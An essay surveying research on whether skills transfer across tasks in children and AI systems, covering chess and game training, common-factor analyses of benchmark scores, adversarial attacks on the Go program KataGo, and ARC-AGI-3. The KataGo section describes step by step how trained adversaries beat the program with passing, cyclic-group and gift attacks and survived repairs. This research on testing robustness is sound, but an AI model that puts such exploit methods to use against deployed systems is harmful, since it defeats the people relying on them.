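In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), Sala and Gobet reviewed studies of chess lessons, music lessons and memory training. Effects were smaller in better-designed studies, such as those with active control groups. They concluded that far transfer, meaning transfer between tasks with little in common, rarely happens.

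They also ran their own experiments. In the larger one, 233 pupils learned chess, learned checkers or had only their usual lessons. After the chess group had completed 25 hours of chess, the three groups did not differ significantly in mathematical problem-solving. *Chess in Schools* (Jerrim and colleagues, 2016) describes a much bigger trial, with about 4,000 pupils in 100 English primary schools. A year after the lessons ended, the chess pupils were no better at mathematics than the others.

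These trials can't rule out a benefit from thousands of hours of chess, because researchers can't randomly assign children to become masters. But they make it likely that the correlation among players comes mostly from which people take up the game and do well at it.

Chess expertise also seems to consist largely of knowledge about chess. In a 1973 experiment by William Chase and Herbert Simon, a master who had briefly seen a position from a real game could rebuild most of it from memory. When the pieces were placed at random, he did little better than a beginner. His practice had taught him thousands of patterns without improving his memory in general.

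### From chess games to chess puzzles

Language models allow cleaner experiments, because researchers can copy a model and train each copy differently. One such experiment, in *Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026), tested transfer between very similar tasks. Tang trained small models from scratch to output the best move in a chess position, using only chess positions and moves. Each model had 25 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

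One model learned from 13.3 million puzzle positions. The other learned from 54,681 positions from games the engine Stockfish played against weakened versions of itself. Tang tested both on 600 positions from puzzles with a forced checkmate in one, two or three moves, after removing any test positions from the puzzle training set. The puzzle-trained model found 81.7% of the best moves and the game-trained model found 2.2%. The game-trained model produced a legal move 28.3% of the time, compared with 98.5% for the puzzle-trained model.

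This comparison can't show whether skill transfers from chess games to chess puzzles, because the two models' training also differed in other ways. The puzzle collection was 244 times larger, and the model trained on it processed 500 billion characters of text, compared with 25 billion for the game-trained model. The game-trained model still saw each of its positions about 12 times as often, which would have encouraged it to memorize them. A fair comparison would need a third model trained on 54,681 puzzle positions. Tang acknowledges that the result doesn't discredit a larger model that other researchers had trained on many more engine-labelled positions.

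Tang's stronger point is that a high puzzle score can't by itself be evidence of wider understanding. A version of his model trained on both collections found the right first move in 70.3% of puzzles across 20 themes. C1-4B, a chess-trained language model about 160 times its size, had a reported score of 53.6% on a different sample of the same themes. Its developers had suggested it could give people explanations grounded in expert knowledge. Tang's model can't explain anything or do anything outside chess puzzles.

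### Training on games and testing on mathematics

Other researchers have looked for transfer between much less similar tasks, with more success. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by having them play three simple games against themselves: tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a form of poker played with only three cards. The training contained no mathematics problems. The researchers then gave the models eight tests, mostly of mathematics but also of science and general knowledge.

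Qwen3-4B-Base's average score rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, and the larger Qwen3-8B-Base's rose from 39.5% to 49.6%. Both are base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little or no further training to answer questions well. Models that already had such training gained much less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 23.9% to 25.9%, and a small model trained to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers went from 60.4% to 61.8%.

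Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4%, nearly the full gain. A game with three cards can't contain much mathematics, so the training probably made the model use abilities it already had. Liu and colleagues had another language model classify the written reasoning to look for such abilities. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, presumably because few of the problems called for it.

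The researchers also varied the opponent, which works somewhat like an active control group. Practice against a player that moved at random did not improve reasoning. Practice against a fixed language model helped at first, but the gains levelled off once the learner could exploit its weaknesses. Playing games was therefore not enough to sustain the gains without an opponent that kept improving.

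Transfer between games was less clear. A model that had practised only poker won 91.7% of its games of Pig Dice, another game of chance, against models that had practised only tic-tac-toe or only negotiation. The negotiation model won 1.1% of its games in these matches, but 98.6% of its Pig Dice games against Gemini 2.0 Flash. These win rates depend heavily on the opponent, so they are a poor measure of how much skill transferred.

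In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images as well as text, to play the arcade game Snake and to judge how far a pictured object had turned. Its average rose from 47.7% to 50.6% on three tests of mathematics with pictures, and from 44.8% to 57.1% on geometry. Its score on arithmetic questions about scenes of coloured blocks rose from 54.9% to 81.7%. Its general visual ability hardly changed.

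As a control, the researchers rewarded a model for matching random moves in Snake, and its average over the three groups of tests rose only from 49.1% to 49.4%. With correct labels the average reached 62.3%, so the model had to learn something about Snake for its other scores to improve.

The small gain in mathematics may owe more to mathematical advice in the prompts than to the game. The prompts for Snake included advice that GPT-4o had written, such as calculating distances on the grid. A model trained on Snake without this advice scored 48.0% on the mathematics tests, barely above the original 47.7%, though it still did very well on the block scenes.

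Xie and colleagues also report that their model beat MM-Eureka, a version of the same model trained on mathematics, by 28.7 points in geometry. Nearly all of this gap came from one test, on which MM-Eureka scored 3.8% and the untrained model had scored 45.6%. A drop that large looks more like a problem with how MM-Eureka formatted its answers than a loss of skill at geometry. On the three mathematics tests, the two models scored almost the same, at 50.6% and 50.1%.

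Some skills didn't transfer even to other video games. Across seven Atari games, the model's total score rose from 1,253 to 2,251, but most of the increase came from two games that award points by the hundred. It got no better at Pong, and on Breakout its score fell from 9 to 0.

*Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) reports a different kind of transfer. An agent trained on the puzzle game Minesweeper learned to play FrozenLake, in which a player crosses a grid without falling into holes, and an agent trained on FrozenLake learned Minesweeper. The language model didn't change during the second game, so the agent had to improve by working out the new rules and planning with them. General-purpose models can learn the rules of many small games without this training, so practice on the first game accounts only for what an untrained copy could not have done.

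### Practice and imitation

Mathematics is a more demanding skill to start from, and developers put great effort into it. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models that had become good at mathematics and found that many had not improved at other tasks or had got worse at them. The training method predicted the outcome better than model size did.

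To check this, they took Qwen3-14B-Base and trained copies of it on the same mathematics problems in two ways. Some copies imitated worked solutions from a larger model, which researchers call supervised fine-tuning. Another learned by reinforcement, with a reward for each correct answer, as R1-Zero had. The other game experiments included the same comparison:

| Training and test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement |
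|---|---|---|---|
| Three games, then eight reasoning tests (Qwen3-4B-Base) | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Three games, then eight reasoning tests (model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers) | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |
| Snake, then mathematics with pictures | 47.7 | 38.0 | 49.4 |
| Snake, then block scenes | 54.9 | 71.5 | 82.6 |
| Mathematics, then four other reasoning tests | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Mathematics, then four tests that need less reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

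Reinforcement did better than imitation in every row, and imitation sometimes did serious damage. The 51.0 is the average of the four scores that Huan and colleagues list, although they report 60.0 as the average for that row.

The fifth row overstates how much transfer both methods produced. The score on one of its four tests, on planning, rose from 10.7% to more than 65% with either kind of training, which suggests that the base model had mainly been failing to answer in the expected way. Without that test, the average rises from 36.6% to 37.5% with imitation and to 46.2% with reinforcement, so only reinforcement shows much transfer to other kinds of reasoning.

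The same planning test distorts the measure that Huan and colleagues designed for transfer:

transfer index = average relative gain on other tests ÷ average relative gain in mathematics × 100

A relative gain is the improvement divided by the original score, so it can be very large when the original score is low. One of the imitating copies had by far the highest index of the three copies, at 741.5, even though it hardly improved at mathematics and got worse on two of the four other reasoning tests. The separate scores are more informative than the index.

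Huan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement causes less forgetting than imitation because it changes the model less. Imitation shifted the model's word choices a long way from their original pattern, even on questions unrelated to mathematics. Reinforcement, which trains the model on answers it wrote itself, changed them much less, mainly making logical connecting words such as "but" and "so" more likely.

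If reinforcement learning mostly draws out existing abilities, it should do little where those abilities are missing. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found this in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* when they tried to teach chess to three general-purpose models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used DeepSeek's training method and 19,200 puzzle positions. Some models received a reward only for the best move, while others received partial credit based on a chess network's estimate of each move's chance of winning.

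Partial credit usually worked better, but every model levelled off at or below 25–30% of puzzles solved. The chess network that supplied the rewards solved 95.4%. Showing two of the models 1,000 examples of chess reasoning from OpenAI's o3 made their explanations more thorough but did not increase the share of puzzles they could solve.

Hwang and colleagues then tested the original models on two chess skills. Given a position and up to five moves, no model ever wrote down the resulting position correctly. The best model picked the better of two moves 53.7% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning works so well in mathematics because models have already been trained on a great deal of it. These models were small and modestly trained, so the same limit may not apply to larger ones.

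Chess has also been used to test whether training on one task improves performance on others. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) trained the small language model Qwen3-8B on chess discussions and recorded games between language models, then used reinforcement learning with moves scored by Stockfish. They report that the model also improved at programming, competition mathematics and logic puzzles. The school trials found the opposite, but children and small language models aren't closely comparable. A child who learns chess already knows how to work through a problem step by step, whereas a small language model may still be learning to do it reliably.

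All these models started with broad knowledge and skills learned from human text. AlphaZero started without them, and DeepMind trained it separately for each game. Transfer from games to mathematics is therefore evidence about models that are already fairly general. It doesn't suggest that improving a chess engine would make it better at other tasks.

### A common factor

Whether skills are correlated can be measured from test scores alone, without a training experiment. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the rest. He proposed that a common factor, which he called *g*, contributed to performance in all of them. Statisticians find such a factor by looking for a single number per person that accounts for the most variation across all the scores.

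These invented scores show how it works for machines:

| System | Mathematics | Programming | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Model B | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Model C | 60 | 70 | 40 |
| Model D | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| Chess engine | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Among the four models alone, mathematics and chess scores have a correlation of 0.99, so a model's chess score would predict its mathematics score very well. A single factor accounts for 99% of the variation in the three tests. Including the engine changes the correlation to −0.32 and lowers the factor's share to 73%. Mathematics and programming scores remain almost perfectly correlated, because the engine fails at both.

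The four models have not changed. A common factor describes one group of systems on one set of tests, and it may not hold for a system built differently. Someone who had seen only the language models would badly misjudge the engine from its chess score, as Hofstadter misjudged chess programs when he had seen only human champions.

Language models show a strong common factor in their test scores. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), David Ilić analysed 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and a smaller set from another, and reported that one factor accounted for 85% of the variation in scores. But many models on such leaderboards are modified copies of a few originals, so there are far fewer independent examples than models.

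Other analyses find more than one factor behind models' scores. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, examined 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws*, found that the main factor explained about 80% of the variation across standard tests and that two more explained most of the rest. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI named the second factor in Epoch's data "Claudiness". Models high in it, including Anthropic's Claude models, are good at long tasks with software tools but relatively weak at mathematics and vision.

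### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch also uses the common pattern to put models on a single scale. No one test can do this for long, since early models score close to zero on hard tests and recent ones score close to 100% on easy tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and predicts the score from the difference:

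expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

The number *a* sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula, with a benchmark in place of an opponent.

As an invented example, suppose a is 0.1 for two benchmarks with difficulties of 140 and 160. A model with a capability of 150 should score 73% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one. A newer model that takes only the harder test and scores 50% must have a capability of 160. The two models can still be compared because the older model's results connect the two benchmarks. Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

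The formula assumes that a model good enough for a hard benchmark will also do well on easier ones. A chess engine scores nearly 100% on chess puzzles and zero on mathematics, which fits the formula only if the puzzles are easier than the mathematics. A language model that solves the mathematics but fails the puzzles fits only if the puzzles are harder, so no single set of difficulty ratings can be right for both systems.

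The index therefore works as well as it does because the models in it are similar. Its values also depend on which benchmarks exist, and developers write far more tests of programming and mathematics than of cooking or comforting a child. This is the weighting problem that Chilson and Schwitzgebel raised, and a good statistical fit doesn't solve it. A rising index is still much better evidence of broad progress than a rising chess rating, because a model can't raise its score much by improving at only one task.

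### Shared scale and shared data

A common factor in scores across tasks does not necessarily reflect a common ability. Larger models with more training do better at almost everything, so size alone would make scores rise together even if the skills were unrelated. Similarly, children's shoe sizes and vocabularies are correlated because both increase with age.

Suppose that two tests each have a correlation of 0.9 with the logarithm of training compute. If compute were their only connection, their correlation with each other would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the actual figure is 0.85, the part left after allowing for compute is:

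(0.85 − 0.81) ÷ (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.21

An apparently strong link between the two skills would then be mostly an effect of scale.

Published evidence suggests that scale is a large part of the explanation but not all of it. Ilić found a correlation of roughly 0.5 between his factor and model size, so size accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in that factor. Size is a crude measure of scale, because a small model with a lot of training can beat a larger one with little. Ruan and colleagues used training compute instead, and found that general capability rose steadily with the logarithm of compute within a family of models built the same way. However, some families gained much more capability from the same compute than others.

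Shared training data probably matters too. Developers train their models on much the same web pages, books and code, which include mathematics, medicine and chess. More and better text therefore improves many skills at once. Developers also watch the same benchmarks and work on whichever scores are lagging, which would make the scores more similar even if learning one task didn't help with others.

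It may not matter much to a forecaster whether the factor is one ability or many skills that grow together. If developers keep training large models on everything, progress on some tests will continue to predict progress on others. The distinction matters when a developer trains heavily for one test, because scores on other tests would also rise if the factor is one ability, but not if it is many skills that had grown together.

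### How well language models play chess

Chess is a good test of the common factor because few developers seem to have made it a priority. If general capability includes chess, more capable models should play better without special training.

Most language models played chess very badly in 2025. In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had 44 models play 30 games each against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. The models could ask for the current board and a list of legal moves. Only some of the models trained to reason won more games than they lost. Reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, while the others won 0.7%.

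The non-reasoning models lost 71.9% of their games by breaking the format or running out of attempts to make a valid move, errors that had little to do with chess strategy. Even DeepSeek-R1, which excelled at competition mathematics, won only 23.3% of its games and lost 60% through such errors. At its medium setting, o3 won all 30 of its games. Kolasani and colleagues tested o3 at its low setting against an engine with adjustable strength and estimated its rating at 758, slightly above the Chess.com average.

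In ChessArena, thirteen models played more than 800 games, mostly with a list of legal moves in the prompt. None beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateur players. On puzzles, o3 solved 55.6% and Maia-1100 solved 74.6%, while every other general-purpose model scored below 15%. The gap between o3 and the rest was far larger than one would have predicted from their mathematics scores.

Liu and colleagues also tested knowledge of the rules of chess separately from play, and good performance on the first did not guarantee good performance on the second. When given a square, DeepSeek-R1 identified the piece on it every time and listed that piece's legal moves almost perfectly. But when it had to choose a move without a list of legal ones, 17.5% of its choices were illegal.

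The latest ratings come from Bhaskar and colleagues, whose move-explaining chess model is called QUEEN. Each model played 32 games against eight engines, and the researchers fixed the scale to ratings on the site Lichess. The different scales make comparison difficult:

| Test | Best general-purpose model | Others on the same scale |
|---|---|---|
| *LLM Chess*, 2025 | o3 (low setting), 758 | Weakest engine setting, about 250 |
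| *ChessArena*, 2025 | o3, 1948 | Random mover, 1524; Maia-1100, 2220 |
| Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2201 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 2071; median grandmaster, 2730 |

The two ratings for o3 differ by almost 1,200 points because the opponents and scales differ. Maia-1100, which is rated about 1,600 on Lichess, allows a very rough conversion. In ChessArena, o3 was 272 points below Maia-1100, which would put o3 at around 1,330 on Lichess. Gemini 3.1 Pro would then be nearly 900 points stronger than o3.

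If this is even partly right, general-purpose models have improved at chess while improving at many other things, as a common factor would predict. This doesn't prove that there is a common factor, because outsiders don't know how much chess the newer models were trained on. Chess skill also hasn't always followed general capability. In 2023, the programmer Nicholas Carlini found that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct could play respectable chess when he presented the game as a standard written record. Many later and more capable models could not beat an opponent that moved at random, though they were prompted differently. The older model had probably seen many written game records in its training text, which would have given it a narrow skill that depended on the format.

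QUEEN, rated 2697, has about 4 billion parameters but would be expected to score 97.4% against the much larger GPT-5.6 Sol. But its language model reads the internal signals of Leela's chess network at every step, and that network plays very strongly without any search. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced Leela with a written list of the pieces in an early version of QUEEN, that version's rating dropped from 1782 to 514, the same rating they gave C1-4B, which lost all 32 games. QUEEN therefore doesn't show that a small language model can become a strong player by itself.

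QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 53.8% of 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, so it doesn't simply repeat Leela's moves either. An early version that wasn't trained to read Leela's signals also fell to 514, so having an expert network inside was not enough.

QUEEN is a real counterpart to the chess engine in the invented table. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol grade each model's explanations from 1 to 5 for how well they used chess concepts and avoided false statements. Among the general-purpose models, the two strongest players, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also gave the best explanations, scoring 3.61 and 3.30. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, with a chess rating of 1822, scored 2.94. QUEEN's chess rating was 875 points higher than Luna's, but its explanations scored 2.76.

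## How systems behave outside the conditions they were built for

The test scores used to infer a common factor come from systems working under ordinary conditions. They don't measure how a system behaves when an opponent plays strangely, a familiar problem is presented in an unfamiliar form, or nobody explains the task.

### Beating a superhuman Go program by playing badly

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, a program David Wu published in 2019, learned the game by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero did. When Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for ways to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022), it was the strongest publicly available Go program and far stronger than any person.

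Researchers trained an adversary to beat the Go program KataGo, entirely through games against fixed copies of it. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When searching for a move, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It had no access to the network's weights, but it could submit any position and see the output. It started with random weights and played early versions of KataGo, then moved to stronger ones whenever it was winning often enough.

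An early adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while that could still affect the result, and this adversary lost its next 1,000 games. They trained another adversary against the protected version, and it learned to lure KataGo into building a large group of stones that closes into a loop, then capture the whole group. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until late in the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

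This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the attack still won 97% of the time. With 10 million simulations, which take over an hour per move even on expensive home computers, it won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

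The adversarial program beats KataGo, a Go program that beats human professionals, but it plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. Since professionals beat amateurs, no set of Elo ratings can fit all four results. Elo ratings are based on the assumption that a player who beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones.

People can copy the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, Pelrine then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot nine free stones. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, a different Go program, at a setting normally far too strong for human players. Without retraining, the adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero. Pelrine understood the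 idea and could adapt it to a new opponent, while the adversary had mostly learned habits that worked against KataGo.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired program, it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations using a slightly different version of the same attack.

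Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and two others. They ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo then trained against it. They also built a new Go program around a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the type of neural network that KataGo and similar programs use. The table shows how newly trained attackers did against the repaired versions of KataGo. Its 27% figure comes from the team's web page *Beyond the Board*, and its 4% figure from their page *Iterated adversarial training*.

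| Version of KataGo | New attack | KataGo's simulations per move | Games the attack won |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, trained on cyclic positions | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, with more such training | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
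| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. The vision transformer lost to cyclic attacks even though it played at professional level. *Vision transformer*, another of the team's pages, rates it just below superhuman when it uses a lot of search.

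After the repairs, attackers generally won less often than they had against the original KataGo, and more search sometimes stopped them almost completely. But each repair worked mainly against the attacks that KataGo had trained on. The looping groups differ in ways that hardly matter to a person, and Tseng and colleagues think the defence is simple enough to explain to a novice. KataGo saw a very large number of examples but did not learn the general idea. The latest network tested dates from May 2024, so these results don't show whether later versions have the same weakness.

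Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. If KataGo misjudges looping groups, so does the copy it trains against, which therefore never exploits the mistake. An opponent that plays differently is outside the conditions KataGo trained in, even though the rules and the board are the same.

One reply is that people have exploitable weaknesses too. The experiment was also harsher than anything a human player faces, because KataGo could not learn between games while its opponent could practise against it indefinitely. Someone who could erase a grandmaster's memory after every game and play them millions of times might well find a sequence that always wins. This is a fair reply to the claim that only machines have blind spots, but it doesn't explain why KataGo kept losing to variations after its developer had trained it on the problem, when a human expert would have adapted.

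### The same chess position in a different form

Language models have the breadth that KataGo lacks, so they might cope better when the form of a problem changes. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked six models to score chess positions and then equivalent versions of them. The scores were in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +300 means that White is ahead by about the value of a knight.

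Swapping the colours of the two sides should reverse the sign of the score. Mirroring the board from left to right should not change the score, and neither should describing the position in words instead of the compact code that chess programs use. Rotating the board 180 degrees should not change it either if there are no pawns, the only pieces that move in a fixed direction. The researchers counted two answers as consistent if both were ordinary scores and they agreed to within 300 centipawns, after allowing for any change of sign.

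| Change | Least consistent model | Most consistent model |
|---|---|---|
| Words instead of code | Grok 4.1 Fast, 54.2% | GPT-5.1, 97.4% |
| Colours swapped | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 32.2% | DeepSeek Chat, 77.4% |
| Left and right mirrored | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 27.2% | DeepSeek Chat, 76.0% |
| Board turned half a circle | DeepSeek Chat, 1.6% | Grok 4.1 Fast, 10.6% |

When the colours in one chess position were swapped, Stockfish's score changed from −447 to +425, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave −450 both times. Its score for the original position almost matched Stockfish's, so a test with only that position would have suggested that it could identify the winning side.

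The models did worst on rotated boards, perhaps because they misread the positions rather than because they evaluated them badly. They gave no score for 1,367 rotated positions, and the reason given was nearly always that the position was illegal. In 818 of these answers, the stated problem was that one side had more than one king, although every position had exactly one king of each colour. A rotation reverses the whole order of the pieces in the code, and the models apparently misread the result.

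The positions in the rotated set came from random play with the pawns removed, and in 223 of the 500 pairs the original allowed castling while the rotated version did not. The models were less accurate on these positions even before rotation, so rotation may not explain the whole drop.

An earlier version of the study named GPT-5.1 as the model that rotation affected most, but the revised version withdraws that comparison. The average error left out refusals and scores that mean checkmate, which the other models gave more often. GPT-5.1 usually gave ordinary scores that disagreed, and these raised its average. The study also tested models from late 2025, and five of the six answered without reasoning first. It is therefore better evidence that a broad system can be fragile than of how fragile current systems are.

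Song and colleagues also gave the models 500 illegal positions and told them to reject any position that broke the rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 96.0% and DeepSeek Chat only 44.2%. One position had a white pawn on White's own back row, where no white pawn can stand. DeepSeek Chat scored it as completely winning for White, GPT-5.1 gave +250 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 0.

Stockfish also returned a score for the illegal position, +511. Nobody had asked it to check legality, and in normal use it only receives positions from real games. It is very strong at chess, but that skill doesn't include rejecting illegal positions. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to score the position, even though it was one of the less accurate models at scoring legal ones.

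Testing a system on randomly chosen positions can miss its worst weaknesses. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes a harsher test, similar to the attack on KataGo, for models that have learned chess by predicting moves. An opponent makes only legal moves, but each turn it picks the one most likely to make the model reply with an illegal move. A model that has learned the rules should still make only legal moves, but one that has only learned what common games look like may not. The researchers also test the models against opponents that move at random, to measure how much the deliberate search for errors adds.

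### Games without instructions

Song and colleagues told their models what to do, but the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that develops Chollet's approach to testing, wanted to see how systems handle tasks that nobody has explained. Its earlier tests were puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists exploration, planning, memory, working out goals and alignment as the new abilities that the foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-3, would require.

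An ARC-AGI-3 environment is a small video game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player receives no instructions and has to find out by experiment what each action does, what it controls on the screen and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the same mechanics in harder ways, so the player also has to remember and reuse what it has learned. According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that the organizers use for official tests, and 55 more for a competition.

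The score depends on how many actions the player takes, as *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains. For each level, the foundation compares this number with a human baseline. *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula:

level score = (human actions ÷ player's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

The baseline is roughly the number of actions a typical person needed, counting only first-time players who finished the level. An unfinished level scores zero. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. The score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels the player finished, so speed on easy levels can't make up for missing the hard ones.

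Here is an invented game with three levels:

| Level | Weight | Human actions | Player's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 50 | Never finished | 0 |

The player scores (1 × 1.00 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0) ÷ 6 = 25%. It would have scored 50% if it had finished level 2 as quickly as a person.

Squaring the ratio makes low scores hard to interpret. A system would score only 1% if it finished every level but took ten times as many actions as a person. This suits Chollet's aim of measuring learning efficiency, but a score near zero doesn't prove that a system can't solve the games.

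When the foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment, and the best AI, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In July, the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra from the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The two results come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model each screen, passes its chosen action to the game and manages the record of what has happened. The foundation uses the 62.7% from its Standard harness for comparisons because that harness works the same way for models from every company. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for managing context, the material a model can take into account at one time. A long game produces more screens than a model can easily handle,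 so some have to be shortened or dropped.

The harness accounts for the difference between the two scores, but Astra reached 62.7% without OpenAI's features, about twice the July record. Software for managing context also doesn't contain the rules of a hidden game, so the model presumably still had to work them out. The news site The Next Web was therefore only partly right in its September 2026 headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra probably scored lower on the Standard harness because it often lost track of things it had already discovered.

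The gap may also be smaller than it looks. A player that matched the human baseline on every level would score 100%, while one that took 26% more actions on each level would score about 63%. A modest amount of repeated exploration would be enough to produce the lower score, though Astra's results could also combine efficient levels with unfinished ones.

Whether the 99.9% counts as Astra's ability depends on what is being tested. The foundation set out to measure memory, among other abilities, so a harness that helps with memory does part of the test for Astra. But people also keep notes, and anyone using Astra for real work will use it with whatever software makes it work best, so for that purpose the system is the model and harness together. The higher score is then good evidence of general ability, provided that the harness's features also help with tasks unlike these games. If OpenAI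 had tuned them to this kind of game, its engineers would deserve some of the credit, as Deep Blue's did.

The same doubt applies more weakly to the models themselves. The games in the official test were new to Astra, but developers had been able to study the 25 public games since March and knew that a grid game without instructions was coming. The foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra has artificial general intelligence.

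*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that results on ARC-AGI-3 depend on perception rather than planning, and *VISTA* proposes a harness that presents the games visually. If perception is the main difficulty, a model that receives the screen as thousands of numbers may fail for much the same reason as the models that saw two kings on a rotated chessboard. Such systems need to be compared carefully because they are tested under different conditions. *Schema*'s system played only the public games, because the foundation doesn't release the hidden ones for general academic use. Entrants in the foundation's competition play hidden games, but their systems must run offline on a single graphics chip within nine hours.

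### What an odd failure is evidence of

Researchers were arguing about odd failures long before KataGo lost to its adversary. Their usual example was an image classifier that labels a picture correctly but mislabels it after a change too small for people to see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a 2015 paper by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who concluded that such classifiers do not learn the real concepts behind the labels and compared them to a "Potemkin village", a fake front that looks convincing only from the usual viewpoint. In 2018 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus similarly argued that people had credited these systems with concepts the systems didn't have.

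On this reading, KataGo learned a substitute for understanding what makes a group of stones safe. The substitute gave the right answer in nearly every position that came up in self-play, but the adversary found positions where it failed.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel see such failures as typical of strange intelligence. They compare it to flight, which evolved separately in several groups of animals. Each group flies by different means, so conditions that ground one may not affect another, but nobody concludes that only one of them can really fly. They also cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found in 2019 that classifiers respond consistently to patterns that people can't see in altered pictures. The classifiers were using real information that people don't use.

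Both readings fit KataGo's mistakes, which were consistent enough for a person to learn and exploit. As with a win at chess, how much a ridiculous error counts as evidence depends on how often a general system would make it, and human experience is a poor guide to that. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view would be empty if it could excuse every failure as strange, but they limit their claim to failures on a single task or a small range of tasks. Failures across many tasks would still count against a system.

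A system's response to failure may be more informative than the failure itself. Even a very general system will often fail on its first attempt in an unfamiliar environment. A novice Go player who has lost one looping group can learn to watch for others, whatever their shape. KataGo needed its developer to change its training, and even then it mostly learned to handle the shapes it had practised on. This is evidence that KataGo generalizes poorly even within Go, and calling its intelligence strange doesn't weaken that evidence.

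The chess study can't settle whether language models lack general ability, because each model had to answer at once and got no feedback when it misread the board. In ARC-AGI-3, systems see the result of every action and can adjust their approach. Astra's scores on it are therefore better evidence for general ability than a misread chessboard is against it. However, nobody has published results from both tests for the same model, and a model could do well on ARC-AGI-3's games while still misreading rotated chessboards.

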